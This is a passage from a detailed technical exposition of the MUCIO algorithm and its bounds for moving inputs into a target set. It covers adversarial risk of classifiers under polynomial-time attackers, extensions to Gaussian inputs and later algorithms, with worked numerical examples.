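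Under this rule, the partial expectation never reaches zero. Keeping a value leaves it above e^(−λ) · p, and switching to the best value never lowers it. After n coordinates, it is therefore still above ε · e^(−λn). By then it can only be 0 or 1, so it must be 1, and the output is in S. With exact partial expectations, MUCIO succeeds on every input for any λ. The additive rule needed a small λ to avoid failure, but here λ only affects the number of changes.

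The secret run s from the earlier examples shows how selective the rule is. When S is the set of runs that agree with s in at least 5,117 of 10,000 places, making the first flip agree raises the partial expectation by 2.7%. This is below the threshold set by λ ≈ 0.0303, the value that suits this example, so MUCIO keeps the first flip whether or not it agrees. If about half of the flips that follow agree with s, the target gets harder to reach and each remaining flip matters more. After about 1,200 flips, a disagreement lowers the partial expectation by more than the threshold allows, and MUCIO starts to replace flips that disagree.

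MUCIO is an online algorithm: it decides on each coordinate before seeing the later ones.

### Five coins by hand

Suppose x consists of five fair coin flips and S is the set of runs with at least four ones. Six of the 32 possible runs are in S, so ε = 6/32. The formula derived below gives λ ≈ 0.82, so e^λ ≈ 2.27 and e^(−λ) ≈ 0.44. The first rule never applies, because fixing one fair coin can at most double the partial expectation. MUCIO therefore replaces a 0 when keeping it would reduce the partial expectation to 44% or less of its previous value.

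The table follows the input 00000.

| Coin | Partial expectation before | If the coin is 1 | If the coin is 0 | Share left by keeping 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/32 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 33% | change to 1 |
| 2 | 5/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 40% | change to 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 50% | keep 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0% | change to 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | change to 1 |

The output is 11011, which takes four changes. This is the minimum because the input has no ones and S requires four. MUCIO can keep the third coin because the run may contain one 0.

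MUCIO does not always find the nearest point in S. The input 01111 is already in S, but MUCIO changes its first coin before seeing the rest. It also makes one more change than necessary on 10111 and 00111, and it makes the minimum number of changes on the other 29 inputs. Over all 32 inputs, MUCIO makes 1.63 changes on average, compared with a minimum of 1.53.

### The average number of changes

Let K be the number of changes, and suppose again that MUCIO knows the partial expectations exactly. The proof tracks ln(1/p), which Etesami and colleagues call a potential function. On every input, it falls from ln(1/ε) to 0, because the final partial expectation is always 1. If each change lowers the potential by about λ, and kept values do not raise it by much, K cannot be large.

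Kept values do raise it slightly. Suppose a coordinate multiplies p by 1.03 or 0.97 with equal probability. The average of p stays the same, but the average of ln p falls by 0.00045, because ln p falls more when p decreases than it rises when p increases. Over 10,000 coordinates, the fall adds up to 4.5. The proof has to show that the fall is never much larger than in this example.

The precise claim is that, given the coordinates settled so far, the potential falls on average by at least

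λ · Pr[change] − λ²/2

at the next coordinate. If the first rule applies, MUCIO makes a change and p grows by a factor of at least e^λ, so the potential falls by at least λ and the claim holds.

If the first rule does not apply, let r be the factor by which the value in x would multiply p. It has mean 1 and is always below e^λ. Let t be the larger of r and e^(−λ). Then t lies between e^(−λ) and e^λ, and its mean is at least 1. There are two possibilities:

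- MUCIO keeps the value. Then r is above e^(−λ), so p is multiplied by exactly t.
- MUCIO replaces the value. Then t equals e^(−λ), and the best value multiplies p by at least 1, which is e^λ · t.

ln p rises by at least ln t + λ if there is a change, and by at least ln t otherwise. We still have to show that the mean of ln t is at least −λ²/2.

This follows from Hoeffding's lemma. If a random variable X has mean 0 and always lies in an interval of length L, then the mean of e^X is at most e^(L²/8). Let m be the mean of ln t and set X = ln t − m, which lies in an interval of length 2λ. By the lemma, the mean of t is at most e^m · e^(λ²/2). Since the mean of t is at least 1, m is at least −λ²/2.

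Adding up the claim over all n coordinates gives ln(1/ε) ≥ λ · E[K] − nλ²/2, and therefore

E[K] ≤ ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2.

A large λ makes each change count for more but allows more drift from kept values. The two terms balance at λ = √(2 · ln(1/ε)/n), and the average number of changes is then at most

√(2n · ln(1/ε)).

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, λ is about 0.0303 and MUCIO makes at most about 303 changes on average. The additive rule's bound for the same set was about 46,000. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the average distance by about 152 changes in this example, and MUCIO's average budget is always exactly twice that bound.

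### A strict limit on changes

The average budget does not limit the changes to any one input. For that, Etesami and colleagues prove a bound on the tail:

Pr[K ≥ k] ≤ e^(nλ² − kλ)/ε.

The original proof uses induction on the number of coordinates, but the argument is shorter if we track Q = e^(λK)/p, where K counts the changes so far. When the first rule applies, e^(λK) grows by a factor of e^λ and p grows by at least as much, so Q does not increase. When MUCIO keeps a value, Q is multiplied by 1/t. When it replaces a value under the second rule, Q grows by a factor of at most e^λ, which again equals 1/t. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to −ln t, shows that the mean of 1/t is at most e^(λ²).

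The mean of Q therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(λ²) at each coordinate. Q starts at 1/ε and ends at e^(λK), because the final p is 1. So the mean of e^(λK) is at most e^(nλ²)/ε, and applying Markov's inequality to e^(λK) gives the tail bound.

For a given k, the exponent is smallest when λ = k/(2n), which turns the bound into e^(−k²/(4n))/ε. This equals δ when

k = 2√(n · ln(1/(εδ))).

If MUCIO stops once it has used up this budget, it fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs. For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the strict budget is about 607 changes. The best λ is the same for both budgets whenever ε = δ, so in this example, with a single λ, MUCIO makes at most 303 changes on average and more than 607 on at most 1% of inputs.

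The parameter settings at the end of the proof by Etesami and colleagues give a different strict budget, √(2n · ln(8/δ) · ln(2/ε)), which multiplies two logarithms instead of adding them. This budget is about 842 in this example, and it grows faster than the bound in the main theorem when ε and δ shrink together. The budget derived from the tail bound has the same form as the theorem's.

The table shows both budgets for n = 10,000, with λ set separately for each. The strict budget allows failure on 1% of inputs. The last column gives the distance within which, by McDiarmid's inequality, 99% of inputs have a point of S.

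| Probability of S | Average budget | Strict budget | Distance known to suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 118 | 460 | 211 |
| 10% | 215 | 526 | 259 |
| 1% | 303 | 607 | 303 |
| 0.01% | 429 | 743 | 366 |
| 0.0001% | 526 | 858 | 415 |

Making S ten thousand times less likely, from 1% to 0.0001%, raises the strict budget by only about 40%. Under the additive rule, the budget would grow ten thousand times. The strict budget is always between 2 and 2.83 times the distance given by McDiarmid's inequality, because this algorithm has to find the point, while the inequality only shows that it exists.

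### Coordinates with different costs

Some coordinates may be harder to change than others. Etesami and colleagues prove their result for a weighted Hamming distance, in which changing coordinate i adds αᵢ to the distance. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to n. The ordinary Hamming distance is the case where every weight is 1.

MUCIO then uses the thresholds e^(λαᵢ) and e^(−λαᵢ), so changing a coordinate with a larger αᵢ requires a larger gain. In the proof, a change lowers the potential by λαᵢ, and the drift at each coordinate is at most λ²αᵢ²/2. The total drift is still at most nλ²/2, so the two budgets have the same formulas as before but now limit the total weight of the changed coordinates.

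For example, suppose changing a coordinate has weight 0.2 for half of 10,000 coordinates and 1.4 for the other half. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.6% of p for the lighter coordinates and 4.3% for the heavier ones. The average total weight of the changes is at most 303, which is enough for about 1,500 changes to lighter coordinates or 217 to heavier ones.

The cost of a coordinate can depend on the values of the coordinates before it. Talagrand's inequality, a stronger concentration result, allows the costs to depend on the whole input, including later coordinates. MUCIO does not provide an algorithmic version of that inequality, and Etesami and colleagues leave open whether one is possible.

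### Giving up when the partial expectation is too small

When an attacker estimates partial expectations instead of computing them exactly, the multiplicative rule is more demanding than the additive one because it requires a small relative error. To get 100 random completions in S, the attacker must sample about 10,000 if p is 0.01, but 10 billion if p is 10⁻⁸. The rule only guarantees that p stays positive. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, it would in principle allow p to fall to about 10⁻¹³⁴, which is too small to distinguish from zero by sampling.

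Etesami and colleagues therefore add an abort step. If the partial expectation falls to e^(−τ) · ε or less, for a suitable number τ, MUCIO aborts and leaves the remaining coordinates unchanged. As printed, the condition tests the value in x before MUCIO decides whether to replace it. This would make MUCIO abort at the fourth coin in the example above, where keeping the 0 would have made success impossible. The proof uses the version that works, which tests the partial expectation after the decision.

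Aborting is unlikely because only kept values can lower p. Each of them lowers ln p by less than λ. If we count changed coordinates as steps of zero, the average step is at least −λ²/2, again by Hoeffding's lemma. For the λ that minimises the average budget, these average losses add up to at most ln(1/ε) over the whole run. To reach the abort threshold, p has to fall much further than that by chance. Azuma's inequality bounds the probability of this at any given coordinate by

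e^(−(τ − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)).

Etesami and colleagues multiply this by n to cover all the coordinates. With their choice of τ = ln(1/ε) + 2√(ln(2n/δ) · ln(1/ε)), the total probability of aborting is at most δ/2, plus a small allowance for estimation errors. In the example with n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, τ is about 21, and MUCIO aborts only if p falls below about 8 in a trillion.

Q gives a simpler and stronger bound. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers a whole sequence, the probability that p ever falls to ηε is at most η · e^(nλ²), which equals η/ε² for the same λ. An abort threshold of 5 in a billion would then be low enough in this example, and estimates at that level need about 600 times fewer samples than estimates at 8 in a trillion.

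### The running time

MUCIO runs in polynomial time but is impractical. The proof requires estimates with a relative error of at most γ = δ/(24n²), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹² in the example. Even when p is 1/2, an estimate this accurate takes about 1/γ², or 6 × 10²², random completions. At a billion completions per second, one estimate would take nearly two million years, and MUCIO needs at least one for each of the 10,000 coordinates.

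The paper prescribes far more completions, because it also allows for very small partial expectations and a high level of confidence. The number is 8/(γ³ · e^(−τ) · ε), or about 10⁴⁶ per estimate in the example. It grows no faster than n⁷/(δ⁴ε³), so it is polynomial in n, 1/δ and 1/ε. If a coordinate has too many possible values to try, MUCIO also has to draw 1/(γ² · e^(−τ) · ε) candidate values and make an estimate for each.

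Much of the 10⁴⁶ comes from how the proof accounts for errors. The proof uses γ both as the size of the error and as the probability of exceeding it. A standard Chernoff bound would reduce the figure to about 6 × 10³⁵. The proof also adds up the estimation errors from all n coordinates. For coordinates with only a few possible values, we can avoid this by tracking the true partial expectations and using the estimates only to make decisions. An error then shifts the threshold at one coordinate but does not carry over to the next.

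This version of the argument works with relative errors of up to λ/20, or about 0.15%, but the average budget in the example rises from 303 to about 419 changes. When p is 1%, an estimate this accurate takes about a billion completions, so a search through 10,000 coin flips would take roughly 2 × 10¹³ completions if p stayed near 1%. Large computing clusters can do that many simple operations, but each completion also needs a membership query. If S is an error region and a person has to supply each true label, no attacker could make nearly that many queries.

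### Why nearby queries are not enough

MUCIO spends nearly all of its time on random completions far from x. Etesami and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm cannot, in general, save this time by querying only points close enough to x to be a valid output. For uniformly random bits and any constant c between 0 and 1/2, an efficient search for a point of S within n^(1/2 + c) changes must sometimes query points further away than that.

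The proof starts by observing that querying gives such an algorithm no useful information before it succeeds. If the algorithm queries a nearby point and the answer is "yes", that point is a valid output and the algorithm can stop. Every earlier answer is "no", so the full list of queries can be fixed in advance.

A list of points written in advance fails against a target set that depends on a secret. Let S contain the runs that agree with a random secret run s in at least half of all coordinates. A typical x outside S falls short of half by some multiple of √n. The listed points do not depend on s, so changing d coordinates of x to reach one of them is as likely to lose agreement as to gain it, and the net change is usually only about √d. If d is much smaller than n, the chance of making up the shortfall is smaller than 1 divided by any power of n, so trying polynomially many points does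 not help.

This lower bound describes what happens as n grows, and random search near x can still succeed on many moderately long inputs, such as those with n = 10,000. Suppose the target is the set of runs that agree with s in at least 5,117 places, and the input agrees in 5,000. Changing 607 randomly chosen flips reaches the set with a probability of about 1 in 2 million, so a few million nearby queries would probably find a point within MUCIO's strict budget, with far less computation than MUCIO needs. But an input that agrees in only 4,884 places has to gain 233, and the probability falls to around 10⁻²⁰. With a million flips and the budget scaled up to match, even a typical input has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. Random search therefore cannot replace MUCIO's guarantee for 99% of inputs.

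### A tighter algorithm for coin flips

*Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) later removed the constant factor from the budget for uniformly random bits. Its algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the exact distance in Harper's theorem. In the five-coin example, S contains 6 of the 32 runs. By Harper's theorem, at least 16 runs lie within one change of any set of that size, at least 26 within two changes and at least 31 within three. The 2021 algorithm reaches S from almost the same shares of runs, even though it sees the coins one at a time. For 10,000 flips and a 1% target set, it needs about 233 changes to succeed on 99% of inputs, whereas MUCIO's strict budget is 607.

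The new algorithm uses a function, rather than a fixed threshold, to decide which flips to change. The function gives a guaranteed probability of success for each combination of partial expectation, flips left and changes left. Its value comes from Harper's theorem when the partial expectation equals the probability of a Hamming ball, and it is linear between those points. At each flip, the algorithm either keeps the result or reverses it, which uses up one change, depending on which option has the better guarantee.

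Most of the proof shows, by induction on the number of flips, that these choices achieve the guarantee for every set S. If the probability of S does not equal that of any Hamming ball, seeing the coins one at a time requires at most one more change than seeing the whole run first. If the algorithm succeeds on some share of runs, at least that share must lie near S, so the argument is also a new proof of Harper's theorem.

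The algorithm also needs less accurate estimates. They can have a fixed absolute error, so it doesn't need the abort step. If the success probability may fall short of the guarantee by 1%, an absolute error of 5 × 10⁻⁹ is small enough for 10,000 flips and a 1% target set. Each estimate then requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ completions, far fewer than the 10⁴⁶ prescribed for MUCIO. At a billion completions per second, one estimate would still take about ten years.

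For other product distributions, the 2021 paper improves the guarantee only for small budgets. It modifies the additive rule so that even a single change brings a provable gain, but the guaranteed success probability never exceeds about 86%. For success probabilities close to 1, the paper refers back to MUCIO.

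## Adversarial risk under polynomial-time attackers

MUCIO is an attack on a classifier when the target set is the classifier's error region. This attack gives a lower bound on computational adversarial risk for every classifier with non-negligible error, if the inputs come from a product distribution and the attacker can obtain true labels.

### The evasion theorem

Let the inputs have n independent coordinates, and let ε be the classifier's error rate. The attacker can query the classifier and the true labelling at any point and can draw fresh inputs. Etesami and colleagues show that this attacker can move a random input into the error region with probability at least 1 − δ by changing at most a constant times √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates. The attack runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. With MUCIO's tail bound, the constant is 2, apart from a small allowance for estimation errors.

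The proof takes one step: the attacker runs MUCIO and answers each membership query by comparing the classifier's label with the true label.

The same bound can be written in terms of risk. With budget b, the computational adversarial risk is at least

1 − e^(−b²/(4n))/ε.

For a classifier with 1% error on 10,000 independent bits, adversarial risk is at least 99% when the attacker can change 607 bits, or about 6% of the input. With this budget, the tail bound limits MUCIO's failures to 0.97% of inputs, and accurate estimates can keep all other failures below the 0.03% needed to stay within 1% overall. For a million bits, 6,070 changes, or about 0.6% of the input, are enough. Short inputs are better protected, since the bound for 1,000 bits is 192 changes, or about 19%.

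A defender can also use the formula to find how low a classifier's error rate must be. If the attacker may change 10% of 10,000 bits, the error rate would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion to keep the computational adversarial risk below 50%.

Training the classifier differently doesn't help unless it lowers the error rate. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody define robustness to evasion attacks for a classification problem rather than a learning algorithm. In their definition, a single attacker must succeed against every classifier with error at least ε, whatever the true labelling is. MUCIO meets this standard because it uses the classifier and the true labelling only as oracles.

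### A constant factor in distance

If we compare guarantees that hold for every classifier, limiting the attacker to polynomial time increases the distance they need by at most a constant factor. MUCIO's budget is at most 2.83 times the distance that McDiarmid's inequality gives for an unbounded attacker. For fair coin flips, the 2021 algorithm removes that factor, so limiting computation barely helps the defender in that case.

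The two attackers can still differ in how often they succeed against the same classifier with the same budget. Suppose a classifier errs on all runs that agree with a secret run s in at least 5,117 of 10,000 places, which is about 1% of runs, and also errs at random on each other run with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. These scattered errors have no measurable effect on the error rate, but about 2,000 of them lie within 10 changes of any given run. An unbounded attacker therefore almost always succeeds with 10 changes. An attacker who can make only a trillion queries has practically no chance of hitting a scattered error, so with 10 changes it can succeed only on the 1.7% of runs that agree with s in at least 5,107 places.

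*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes the 2018 result as identifying settings in which polynomial-time attackers are as strong as unbounded ones. In this example, the two are equally strong at 607 changes, where both succeed on at least 99% of inputs, but far from equally strong at 10 changes.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to perform about as well as someone who knows the classifier exactly. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The scattered errors are an extreme case, since finding even one of them takes about 10³⁰ queries on average. MUCIO avoids this difficulty because it only has to stay within a budget that is sufficient for all classifiers, rather than find the best attack on a particular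 one.

### Access to labels and inputs

The attacker needs three kinds of access:

- the classifier's label for any input the attacker submits;
- the true label of any such input;
- fresh, unlabelled inputs from the distribution.

Unlabelled inputs are the easiest to get. Because the coordinates are independent, the attacker can get a random completion by taking a fresh input and replacing its first i coordinates with the values already fixed.

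An attacker could realistically query the classifier, but not as many times as the attack requires. Even the more efficient version of MUCIO takes about 2 × 10¹³ queries for 10,000 coin flips, and the operator of an online service could block the attacker long before that. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier would not have this problem.

The true labels are the hardest requirement to meet. A labelled data set cannot replace the oracle, because MUCIO needs labels for inputs that begin with particular values. Once it has fixed the first 40 fair coin flips, only about one labelled example in a trillion starts with the same 40 values.

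A second, more accurate classifier is not a safe substitute either. Suppose there are two labels, the classifier under attack errs on 1% of inputs, and the substitute errs on 0.1%. When they disagree on a random input, the classifier under attack is wrong at least 90% of the time. But MUCIO may steer the input towards one of the substitute's errors, where the classifier under attack is right, so the 90% figure need not hold for the disagreements it finds.

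If true labels could be computed quickly and exactly, the defender could use that procedure as the classifier and make no errors. The theorem's attacker is therefore most plausible when true labels are slow to compute, for example when the classifier is a quick approximation to a long simulation. The attacker can then run the simulation for selected inputs, even though the defender can't run it for every input. Even so, running 2 × 10¹³ simulations would be infeasible.

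The theorem therefore matters less as a practical attack than as a limit on what a defender can prove. Computational adversarial risk covers every polynomial-time attacker, including one with the labelling procedure built in. If such a procedure exists and the input coordinates are independent, a defender cannot prove security by assuming only a limit on the attacker's running time. The proof must also assume that the attacker does not know the procedure or can make only a limited number of queries.

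*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness through a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input, and gives the attacker that input and oracle access to the classifier. The attacker wins by returning a nearby input that the classifier mislabels. The attacker has no oracle for true labels, so it can use MUCIO only on tasks where it can compute those labels itself. For images, Garg and colleagues treat human judgement as the true labelling, which no known program reproduces exactly.

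An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's output does not need true labels. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that their attack also works under the prediction-change definition, and the same is true of MUCIO. The target set is then all inputs to which the classifier gives a chosen label. If this set contains half of all runs of 10,000 coin flips, about 460 changes are enough to reach it from 99% of runs. The attack works even against a perfect classifier, because the true label may change along with the output.

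### Attacks restricted to nearby points

Etesami and colleagues derive their lower bound on nearby queries from a theorem about a simpler attacker. This attacker chooses polynomially many points near x before querying any of them, then queries them all and succeeds if at least one is in S. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls queries adaptive when they depend on the answers to earlier ones, so this attacker is non-adaptive.

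The theorem concerns uniformly random bits and constants ε and δ with ε + δ < 1. If all the listed points are within distance n^(1−κ) of x, for some constant κ > 0, then no such attacker can succeed with probability 1 − δ for every set S of probability ε. The condition ε + δ < 1 is needed because an attacker who leaves x unchanged already succeeds with probability ε.

The proof for ε = 1/2 uses a random half-space, the set S of runs that agree with a random secret run s in at least half of their coordinates. A listed point that differs from x in d coordinates is as likely to lose agreements as to gain them. By the Chernoff bound, the net gain is t or more with probability at most

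e^(−t²/(2d)).

Almost half of all inputs lie outside S, and most of these fall short by some multiple of √n. Since δ is below 1/2, we can choose a constant c so small that more than a fraction δ of inputs fall short by at least c√n. With d at most n^(1−κ), a listed point makes up this shortfall with probability at most e^(−c²n^κ/2). The probability that any of m listed points does so is at most m times this bound, which is still negligible if m is polynomial in n. This probability is averaged over all choices of s, so for at least one s the attacker fails on more than a fraction δ of inputs.

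The same calculation applies when S is a smaller ball around s with probability 1%. The table shows how many nearby queries a non-adaptive attacker needs to succeed on just 60% of inputs within the budget from the evasion theorem. The last column shows roughly how much computation the faster version of MUCIO needs. This amount grows as n², and the faster version requires a somewhat larger budget.

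| Number of bits | Budget | Nearby queries needed | Queries by MUCIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 607 | at least 8,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 100,000 | 1,920 | at least 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 6,070 | at least 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Adaptive queries do not help if they all stay within the budget. Every answer before the first valid output is "no", so the attacker could have written the list of queries in advance, and the lower bound for lists applies. This argument fails for queries at points outside the budget, where a "yes" gives the attacker information about S without providing a valid output.

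For half-spaces and balls, an attacker can learn enough from distant queries without choosing them adaptively. In the earlier example of the 1% ball around s, with 10,000 flips, an attacker can query 3.5 million random runs in a single batch, and about 35,000 of them will be in S. At each position, about 51.3% of the runs in S agree with s, so a majority vote among them recovers all of s with a probability of more than 99%. The attacker can then reach S from 99% of inputs with at most 233 changes. The theorem does not rule out this attack, because the queried points are not candidates for the output. But the attack depends on the simple shape of S, while MUCIO works for any set.

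The lower bound also assumes that the oracle answers only "yes" or "no". Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that some researchers use a black-box model in which the attacker also sees the probability that the classifier assigns to each label. Such scores can make nearby queries much more useful. If the oracle in the example returned the number of agreements with s, the attacker could flip each coordinate of x in turn and learn all of s from about 10,000 queries, each only one change away from x. The lower bound is therefore no reason to expect nearby searches to fail against a neural network that reveals its scores or gradients.

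### Cases outside the theorem

The evasion theorem requires independent coordinates, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. MUCIO also extends to random processes in which each value depends on the earlier ones. However, those processes generate the later values after the attacker has changed the earlier ones, whereas in an evasion attack the whole input already exists.

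The difference can be very large. In the earlier example, a single coin flip is written down 10,000 times, and the target is the sequence of all heads. If the flip is tails, an attacker who intervenes in the process needs only one change, because changing the first entry to heads makes all the later entries heads, but an attacker who starts from the completed sequence has to change every entry. For product distributions the two settings are equivalent, because changing one coordinate doesn't affect the others. Garg and colleagues construct a task with dependent coordinates on which unbounded attackers succeed and polynomial-time attackers fail.

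The theorem also depends on Hamming distance. Research on images often uses the ℓ∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so an attacker may alter every pixel, but each only slightly. MUCIO instead replaces a limited number of coordinates with whatever values work best, which could mean turning a black pixel white. That single replacement is already the largest possible change under ℓ∞, so the theorem gives no useful bound for that distance.

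Finally, the attacker's running time grows with 1/ε, so the theorem does not cover classifiers with negligible error. This restriction does not apply to unbounded attackers. If a classifier errs on a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of runs of 10,000 flips, then by McDiarmid's inequality, 99% of runs are still within about 740 changes of an error. Suppose the errors are only the scattered runs from the earlier example, without the ball around s. An unbounded attacker almost always succeeds with 10 changes, but an attacker limited to a trillion queries would almost certainly never find an error, even if it could change every coordinate.

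## Extensions to other distances, Gaussian inputs and averages

MUCIO limits how many coordinates change but not how far each one moves. Etesami and colleagues extend it to other distances through reductions, which turn a search in one space into a search in another where an algorithm already exists.

### Reductions between spaces

Suppose that MUCIO works in space 2 and the attacker's inputs are in space 1. A reduction consists of two efficient maps, f from space 1 to space 2 and g from space 2 back to space 1. Both maps may make random choices. They must satisfy three conditions:

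- f turns a random point of space 1 into an almost random point of space 2, and g does the reverse. "Almost" means that the probability of any event is off by at most a small number ν.
- g does not stretch distances much. If two points of space 2 are k apart, g maps them to points at most wk + b apart, for fixed numbers w and b. Without the b, this is the Lipschitz condition.
- The maps nearly undo each other. Applying f and then g moves a point by at most b.

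To move an input x into a target set S of space 1, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Map x to f(x).
2. Run MUCIO from f(x) to find a point y in S′, the set of points that g has a reasonable chance of mapping into S.
3. Apply g to y, with fresh random choices each time, until the result is in S.

If MUCIO moves f(x) to a point y at distance k, the output g(y) is at most wk + 2b from x, because g(f(x)) is within b of x and g(y) is within wk + b of g(f(x)). MUCIO needs a membership oracle for S′, which the attacker can approximate by applying g to a point many times and testing whether the results are in S.

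As printed, S′ contains the points that g maps into S with probability at least 1/2. This set can be empty. For example, if g spreads each point of space 2 over a small region of space 1, S might contain only 1% of every region. Lowering the threshold to ε/2 repairs the proof. Points below this threshold contribute at most ε/2 to the probability that g lands in S, so S′ has probability at least ε/2 − ν, the figure Etesami and colleagues use. The third step then takes more attempts, but for ε = 1%, two thousand are almost always enough.

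### Gaussian inputs under ℓ1 distance

The ℓ1 distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. MUCIO can already run on Gaussian inputs, because their coordinates are independent, but it may replace a coordinate with a value several standard deviations away. Allowing for the largest possible jumps multiplies the ℓ1 distance by about √ln n. Reducing the problem to coin flips removes this factor.

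The reduction represents each of the n Gaussian coordinates by n bits, using an idea from a 1997 proof by Sergey Bobkov. The number of ones among n fair coin flips is approximately normal, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The map f turns a coordinate x into n bits with about n/2 + x√n/2 ones at random positions. For example, with n = 10,000, x = 1 gives about 5,050 ones. The map g counts the ones and draws a value from the matching interval of the normal distribution.

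Etesami and colleagues' formulas for f and g do not match. Their f divides x by √n where it should multiply, so almost every coordinate gets the same number of ones. Their g is written for a standard deviation of 1/2, and its intervals cover only half of the line. For coordinates with standard deviation 1, the correct interval for a given number of ones has length 2/√n and is centred on (2 · ones − n)/√n.

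Flipping one bit then moves a coordinate by 2/√n, so w = 2/√n. Rounding can shift each coordinate by up to 2/√n as well, and over n coordinates this adds up to b = 2√n. The paper gives b as 1/√n, which is the right order for one coordinate but not for all of them. The main result survives because the search itself also moves the input by a multiple of √n. MUCIO changes at most a constant times √(n² · ln(1/(εδ))) of the n² bits, and multiplying by 2/√n gives an ℓ1 distance of order

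√(n · ln(1/(εδ))).

The paper also wrongly treats ν as negligible. The number of ones is only approximately normal, and the small mismatches in n coordinates add up to a ν of about 0.19/√n. With 10,000 coordinates, ν is about 0.2%, so the reduction doesn't cover target sets with a probability below about 0.4%. Using more bits per coordinate solves this. With m bits, ν falls to about 0.19√n/m and the total rounding error to 2n/√m. The distance due to the search stays the same, because MUCIO changes √(m/n) times as many bits and each change moves its coordinate less by the same factor.

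For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the search moves the input by at most about 1,260 in ℓ1 distance. Rounding can add up to 400 if each coordinate uses 10,000 bits, or up to 4 if each uses 100 million bits. A typical input has an ℓ1 length of about 8,000.

An attacker with unlimited computation needs an ℓ1 distance of at most 465, because Gaussian isoperimetry gives a Euclidean distance of 4.65 and the ℓ1 distance is at most √n times as large. This bound is tight for the target set of inputs whose coordinates sum to more than 233. If the polynomial-time attacker replaces MUCIO with the 2021 algorithm for fair coin flips, its bound drops from 1,260 to about 490. Most of the remaining difference comes from the threshold of ε/2, which the attacker could lower by using more computation. So for Gaussian inputs under ℓ1 distance, as for coin flips, limiting the attacker to polynomial time barely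 changes the distance it needs.

### The gap under Euclidean distance

The result for Euclidean (ℓ2) distance was much weaker. Etesami and colleagues ran MUCIO directly on the Gaussian coordinates. In nearly all inputs, no coordinate is larger than a constant times √ln n, so changing k coordinates moves the input by at most a constant times √(k · ln n). Since k is of order √n, the distance is of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. An unbounded attacker needs only a distance of order √ln(1/(εδ)), which does not depend on n.

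For n = 1,000,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, n^(1/4) is about 32 and √ln(1/(εδ)) is about 3. Constants and logarithms widen this gap, raising the algorithm's bound to around 900, nearly the length of a typical input (1,000).

The loss comes from concentrating the change in a few coordinates. Moving 1,000 coordinates by 1 each gives the same ℓ1 distance as moving a million coordinates by 0.001 each, but the ℓ2 distances are about 32 and 1. An algorithm that decides whether to replace each coordinate is therefore poorly suited to ℓ2 distance, which is smaller when the same total change is spread over more coordinates.

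### An algorithm that spreads the change

Beigi, Etesami and colleagues (2025), in *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces*, removed the dependence on n. Their algorithm also goes through the coordinates in order, but it may adjust every one. When the first i − 1 output coordinates are settled, it chooses the next one as follows:

1. Complete the settled coordinates at random until the full point is in S, and record its i-th coordinate. Repeat this until there are k recorded values.
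2. Draw k − 1 fresh Gaussian values and add xᵢ, the input's own value, to make a second list of k.
3. Sort both lists. If xᵢ has the 40th smallest value in its list, output the 40th smallest recorded value.

Every value the algorithm records comes from a point in S, so it can never fix coordinates that make S unreachable, and its final output is always in S. When the input is random, the output has exactly the same distribution as a random point of S.

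Suppose n = 10,000 and S is again the set where the coordinates sum to more than 233. In a random point of S, each coordinate is on average 0.027 higher than in an ordinary input. Matching by rank therefore tends to raise each xᵢ by about that much. MUCIO would instead replace selected coordinates with the largest values it could find.

The bound on the distance comes from an inequality about transport that Michel Talagrand proved in 1996. Transport means turning random points of one distribution into random points of another while moving them as little as possible. For Gaussian inputs and a target set of probability ε, the mean squared distance can be kept to at most 2 · ln(1/ε), whatever the number of coordinates. For ε = 0.01, this gives a root mean square distance of about 3.03. Beigi and colleagues observe that the inequality still holds if the transport has to choose each coordinate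 before seeing the next, and that rank matching approaches this bound as k grows.

The algorithm does not need MUCIO's abort step. Some partly settled points leave only a small chance of ending in S, and completing them successfully takes many attempts. But the algorithm reaches such points proportionally less often, so the two effects cancel. Each recorded value takes at most 1/ε attempts on average, and the algorithm makes at most kn/ε queries on average. With the constants in the proof, staying within 10% of the ideal distance for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 takes on the order of 10²¹ queries, so this algorithm, too, is impossible to run in practice at that size, even though it is polynomial-time.

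The result bounds an average, so the guarantee for nearly all inputs is weaker. Beigi and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to the distance, which gives √(2 · ln(1/ε))/δ. Applying it to the squared distance gives the better bound √(2 · ln(1/ε)/δ). The table compares the better bound with the distance an unbounded attacker needs for a target set of probability 1%, for any n and ignoring sampling error.

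| Share of inputs that must reach S | Unbounded attacker | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 30 |
| 99.99% | 6.0 | 303 |

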